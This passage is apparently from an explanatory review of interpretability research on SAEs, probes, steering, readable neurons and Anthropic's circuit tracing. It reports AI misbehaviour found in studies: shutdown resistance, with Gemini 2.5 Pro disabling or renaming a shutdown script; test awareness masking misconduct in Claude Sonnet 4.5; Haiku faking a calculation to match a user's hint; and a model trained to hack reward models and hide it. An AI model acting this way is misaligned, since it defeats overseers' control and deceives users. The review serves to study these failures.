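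SAEs still do worse than linear probes in more recent work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations in which every feature is known, so mislabelled data cannot explain the difference. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new design that outperforms earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

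### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts for each layer from the labels of SAE features, so in principle the SAE had a feature for every concept. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, written mostly by a language model. To measure steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. The table shows averages over the two models.

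| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than any of these directions, and LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with little compute, also beat them. The probe was among the best at detection and the worst at steering, as in the example with shared noise. SAE features were poor detectors when Wu and colleagues picked them by their labels, and much better when they used the examples to pick them, so bad labels account for much of the failure at detection. However, the better-chosen features were no better for steering, and they scored only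 just above a classifier that counts words without using the model's activations, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This shows that some SAE features have a strong and predictable effect on behaviour, and that results from a random sample of automatically labelled features understate how well SAE features can steer. It is weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept somebody needs, because they tested only concepts that had a well-matched feature. The LoRA score also came from the original AxBench concepts. They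 did rerun prompting on the new labels, and it still beat feature steering. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

The gap remains large on a different task, steering Llama 3.1 8B to reply in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a difference of means scored 84.5 when computed on activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.

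### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the property first. SAEs don't have this limitation, and their best results in these studies came from exploration. When Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones, one of the strongest appeared to be a feature for question marks, because the harmless data contained questions and the harmful requests were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the probes, so the SAE also helped the ordinary probe, which then outperformed it.

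Even here, simpler methods may be enough. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for punctuation that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe run over a large body of text responded most strongly on punctuation, so it could have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

DeepMind concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering unexpected things, but that building a dataset and training a probe works better for a known target. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result. The 2026 work revises that conclusion only slightly, by showing that well-chosen features can steer better than AxBench suggested.

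Marks thinks the conclusion overlooks cases where people know what they are looking for but can't get data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier of professions had learned to rely on gender. Researchers removed this reliance by deleting the SAE features that looked related to gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than it seemed. Another researcher doubted that such cases would be common, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting data instead.

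### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

Anthropic used both SAE features and steering vectors to investigate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. One safety test had 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as a model deleting evidence of its own misconduct while no log is running. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tried to find out whether this awareness caused the good behaviour.

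They collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content that had become more active on such tests as training progressed. The other four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", by subtracting the activations at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other. Each vector came from a single pair rather than an average over many examples. The researchers then subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token while the model responded to the scenarios.

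Subtracting any of the 14 testing directions made the model mention testing less often. For most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Subtracting ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause them. In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when a testing direction was subtracted. This suggests that the model can recognise a test without saying so, and that reading its output would sometimes miss this.

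The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results and comes from a model that the researchers had altered, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves outside tests. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which was unusual, and Anthropic concedes that the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning. The directions might represent something about ethics as well as testing, though the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

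The effect also varied between tests. The rate rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without steering, the strength of four of the SAE features only weakly predicted which responses from an earlier version of the model would be misaligned. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain part of the good behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't know the mechanism.

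The SAE helped the researchers notice that features related to fakery had grown during training. Once they knew what to look for, they could also get a working direction from a pair of short sentences. In longer simulated conversations, the fake-content feature and the fictional-or-real vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

In another case, researchers explained alarming behaviour without looking at activations. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works through maths problems, running a command to get each new one, and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with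 a warning that running the command again will shut the machine down. If the model allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers.

In 1,000 runs, the model complied with shutdown immediately only 7% of the time. This strict measure counted saving its work first as a failure. When the model was told in advance to allow a possible shutdown, compliance rose to 84%, but in some of the other runs it tried to disable or rename the shutdown script.

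The researchers then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Whenever it failed to comply in the runs with advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. This suggested that it was unclear to the model which instruction took priority.

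A model's written reasoning can be misleading, so the researchers tested the idea by changing the prompt. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did the same when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also did so under the original instructions when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the same three conditions, with 500 runs each.

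The prompt's wording matters a great deal. Palisade's clearer prompts did not eliminate resistance, and when Google DeepMind tested them, they worked less well than DeepMind's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's paper on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most general instructions. DeepMind accepts that resistance could return in a modified setting, and claims only that this setting gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

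Some readers objected that even the clearer prompt only shows that current models give explicit instructions more weight. The traditional worry is that an AI with almost any goal will resist shutdown because it can't achieve the goal once it is off, and these readers thought a model that interferes with a script to finish its maths problems is reasoning this way. A defender of the study replied that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay running, and that the first is enough to explain the results. Both sides would expect a model to comply when the instruction is clear or the task is finished, so these experiments can't settle the disagreement.

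## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Researchers have to fit probes and SAEs to a model before they can learn anything from them. Reading the model's own neurons would skip that step, but most of the field gave this up because neurons seemed unreadable. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that supported this view. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project that used language models to describe neurons automatically, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7% were interpretable.

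GPT-4 wrote and tested the descriptions in the OpenAI project, much as language models now do for SAE features. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had described it badly.

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence. The essay drew attention well beyond the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes Altman's interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

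### Neuron poles and their jobs

Cammarata's main estimate counts neuron poles instead of whole neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero or a positive number, but neurons in most current models can also output negative numbers. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream $r$, passes one through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot r)\,(u\cdot r), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

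The neuron then adds $h$ times its fixed output vector $w$ to the stream. If $g\cdot r = 3$ and $u\cdot r = -2$, then $h \approx -5.7$, so the neuron adds about $-5.7w$. If $g\cdot r$ is −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and $h$ is only about 0.3. Positive and negative values of $h$ push the stream in opposite directions, and each sign is called a pole of the neuron. Counting poles separately makes a model look simpler, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, is counted as two poles with one job each.

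In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These shares depend on which activations one counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The shares also depend on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Automatic tools add errors. One classified the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says he included an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and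 he warns against treating it as precise.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that neurons have become more readable. OpenAI tested whether a short description could predict how strongly a neuron fired, whereas Cammarata tests whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first.

### The cat-and-car neuron

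Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to cases similar to those it already responds to, and then to cases similar to the new ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

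The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V shape found in both. He has also changed his mind about the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Olah saw information about cars apparently spreading into several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. But no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

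Cammarata's training experiments are better evidence than new interpretations of old examples. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

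This is good evidence about one family of image classifiers, but it is harder to apply to language models. Recursive generalization is also easy to over-apply, because a short chain of associations can connect almost any two things. To show that a neuron developed this way, researchers need to observe it during training. Cammarata has done this for some neurons and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even if a neuron's history explains why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", anyone using it as a detector still has to know about both.

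### What this means for superposition

Cammarata's argument is about superposition among neurons, but features can also overlap in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all of which write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. If each neuron's output vector had its own meaning, there would be far more meanings than dimensions, so the vectors would have to overlap. Readable neurons are therefore compatible with superposition in the stream, and would even imply it unless most neurons write combinations of the same few thousand features.

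Much of the evidence for superposition in trained language models comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find many more directions with sensible labels than the activations have dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because wider SAEs find more features and even models with random weights yield features with good labels. Superposition is still plausible in the residual stream.

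### Circuits made of neurons

Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons could compete with SAE features in at least one use. Their main task was grammar: Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They let $m$ be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution to $m$, and kept only the highest. They set every other neuron to its average activation and calculated

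$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result with all the neurons at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's preference. They then did the reverse, setting the circuit to its average and leaving the other neurons alone. This should give a ratio near 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

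About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, roughly as good as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many components. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

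The experiment shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but each of them could still have more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to plural nouns might also respond to tax law, and testing it only on sentences about secretaries and cars wouldn't show this. Arora and colleagues did find neurons with recognisable roles in a second task, where the model has to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Changing small sets of these neurons changed the answer.

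Other influential neurons may not represent concepts at all. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that activity in Gemma 2 2B was spread over many neurons, but small sets of them still had large effects on the output. These neurons often did things like select an answer or suppress generic tokens.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November. The feed-forward layers of such a model contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. At every layer and token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

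The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, a rise of 2.9% would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The result means that weak activations matter little, which helps Cammarata's case, because neurons look messiest when they activate weakly. It does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the surviving neurons differ from token to token.

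*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this holds more widely by measuring how many neurons 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up.

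| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

They also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss. Goodfire's finding of sparsity still holds after these corrections, but the dense models are much less sparse than the model Goodfire chose.

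Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they may respond to few kinds of token because they receive few kinds. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the problem may be smaller there.

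It is hard to understand a model by reading its neurons when 286,000 are kept per token. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a reader would still need a way to combine the labels into an explanation of one predicted word.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron's role in the computation by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output. They then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron whose main mode was for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

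AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. In one test, a language model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because an overly broad description can pass it. "Sport" would be a bad description of a neuron that fires only on tennis, but it would still distinguish tennis articles from random text.

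A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. They switched the neuron off and put the predicted activations in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage they estimated could be repaired, though only for strong activations. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better than OpenAI's in 2023, and the descriptions were tested by intervention as well as by correlation.

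Descriptions can still fail if they cover only what makes a neuron fire and leave out what it adds to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", a word that its automatic description doesn't mention. It does so through its negative pole, by adding $-w$.

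In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also addressed an older objection, that facts are spread over too many neurons to be readable. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares neurons with tools that outperformed sparse autoencoders. Neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but better than keyword or similarity searches. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. This makes neurons a useful starting point when labelled data is unavailable, though a probe is the better detector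 once that data exists.

### From named neurons to an explanation

Many critics accept that individual neurons are more readable than people thought, but doubt that this changes much. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told MIT Technology Review that the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) attributes to Nanda the objection that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

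Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because understanding individual neurons doesn't guarantee understanding what they do together, just as someone can know every word in a contract without knowing what it commits them to. Cammarata partly accepts this criticism. He replied to sceptics that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Reading neurons one at a time could miss an intention to deceive if the model represents it only as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each with an innocent label.

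A neuron's label also depends on the text on which researchers observed it, and a safety auditor most needs the label to be right on text that looks different. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than we could guess from reading the prompt. The post suggests trying Goodfire's methods on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results carry over to their unpublished architectures, although it expects that some will.

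## Tracing circuits from prompt to answer

Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in March 2025 to show how a model's features combine to produce an answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

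### How to build an attribution graph

SAE features are hard to connect in a graph because a non-linear feed-forward layer usually lies between one SAE and the next, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on everything else that is active. Circuit tracing avoids this problem with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that takes the feed-forward layer's input and predicts its output using a few active features.

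Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

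Training minimises the prediction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward layers and keeps the original attention layers. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected copy of this model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which are the proportions in which each head copied from each position. They then freeze these patterns in the copy, along with the factors by which the original model rescaled the stream. Finally, as researchers often do with SAEs, they add an error term at every layer and token so that the copy's output exactly matches the original model's.

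This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it however bad the transcoder was.

Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. The only non-linear step left is each feature's own firing threshold, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the edge between them:

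$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_{\ell}\,e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effective weight. The vector $d_{s,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and the matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from source to target. Error terms and prompt tokens also have edges to features, and features have edges to the possible output tokens.

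Take an invented example in which a "say Paris" feature receives a total input of 4.0.

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" feature | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "capital" feature | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Error terms | – | – | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

The error terms supply 1.5 of the 4.0, so 37.5% of the input is unexplained. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so a researcher can't trace that part further back.

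Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which researchers read through, grouping similar features by hand. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all mattered only because the word starts with D, so the researchers grouped them together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

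The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on that model. In the invented example, a researcher might reverse the "France" feature from 2.0 to −2.0. Its edge to "say Paris" would change from 1.6 to −1.6, lowering the input to "say Paris" from 4.0 to 0.8. If "say Paris" has a threshold of 1, it should switch off. The researcher then makes the same change in the original model and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely. The prediction can fail because the graph treats the 1.5 from error terms as fixed, but the parts of the model that produce it may also respond to the change.

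### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step isn't the whole mechanism.

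Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made it write a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating features for a chosen word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

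For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, while the other determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned these two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, they propose, and to do addition through whatever reduced its errors in training.

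Interventions mostly supported this account. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, however, rather than the 92 we would expect by the same logic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in other kinds of text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it helped the model predict the year, 1995.

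More seriously, a model can also work backward from a user's suggested answer and present the result as its own calculation. In one problem, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Whenever the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's stated result changed too. The graph did not explain why the model relied on the hint.

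Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this aim. Reward models are systems that score answers during training. One feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts when the conversation format was removed. The trained model often added an unrequested verse after a poem because it had learned that reward models gave this higher scores. Suppressing features related to the flaws cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew about the hidden aim, which made the features much easier to find.

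### How much the graphs miss

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the replacement model only roughly reproduces the original. Without error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the small model's, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

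The errors are worst on unusual text. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since jailbreaks often use strange wording.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model then answers. When the researchers artificially activated "known answer" features, Haiku claimed that an invented person, Michael Batkin, played chess. The suppressed features don't appear in the Michael Jordan graph, and the researchers found them only by comparing prompts with known and unknown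 names.

The interventions give encouraging but coarse support for the graphs. Across many pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the model. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later and much worse many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported results for the range of layers where the effect was greatest. Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this chain.

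A trained person takes one to two hours to read a graph, and checking it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, whereas the reasoning that models write out can run to thousands of words. Anthropic (2025) later released a library that produces graphs for open-weight models, so other researchers don't have to build the software themselves, but they still have to interpret the graphs.

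The largest gap is in explaining attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question. It didn't show the important step, how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

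### Explaining where attention looks

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. Suppose SAEs break the stream at the query position into features $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key position into features $u_j$ with activations $b_j$. If $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the score for how well the two positions match is

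$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\left(v_i^{\top} W\,u_j\right),$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that made the head look where it did. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", the model predicted common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads matched a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option made the model choose that option. Error terms obscured the earlier steps, so it remained unclear how the model computed which option was correct.

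The method also found a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others attended to it if the colour was wrong. Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Changing the features that these heads used from yellow to red flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

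Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried accumulated too much error, but this made the effects of features through feed-forward layers nonlinear. An explanation may therefore hold only very close to the prompt it came from. Attending more to one position also leaves less attention for the others, and the method doesn't automatically show why a head ignored them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the joint query-key space into a few interpretable components.

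An attention head can also do more than we can see from a single prompt. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads from Haiku on a broad range of text. Researchers had previously studied one of these heads for its role in measuring line width, but it also joined the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. It attended strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones, a cutoff that was not visible in the feature pairs. The head that selected multiple-choice answers turned out to copy relevant content in many settings. Luger and colleagues think it does the same job in all of them, but they can't yet describe that job precisely enough to test.

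A third head was only partly understood. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, many of its activations didn't clearly fit this pattern.

### Models trained to be readable

These methods all analyze a model after training. Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

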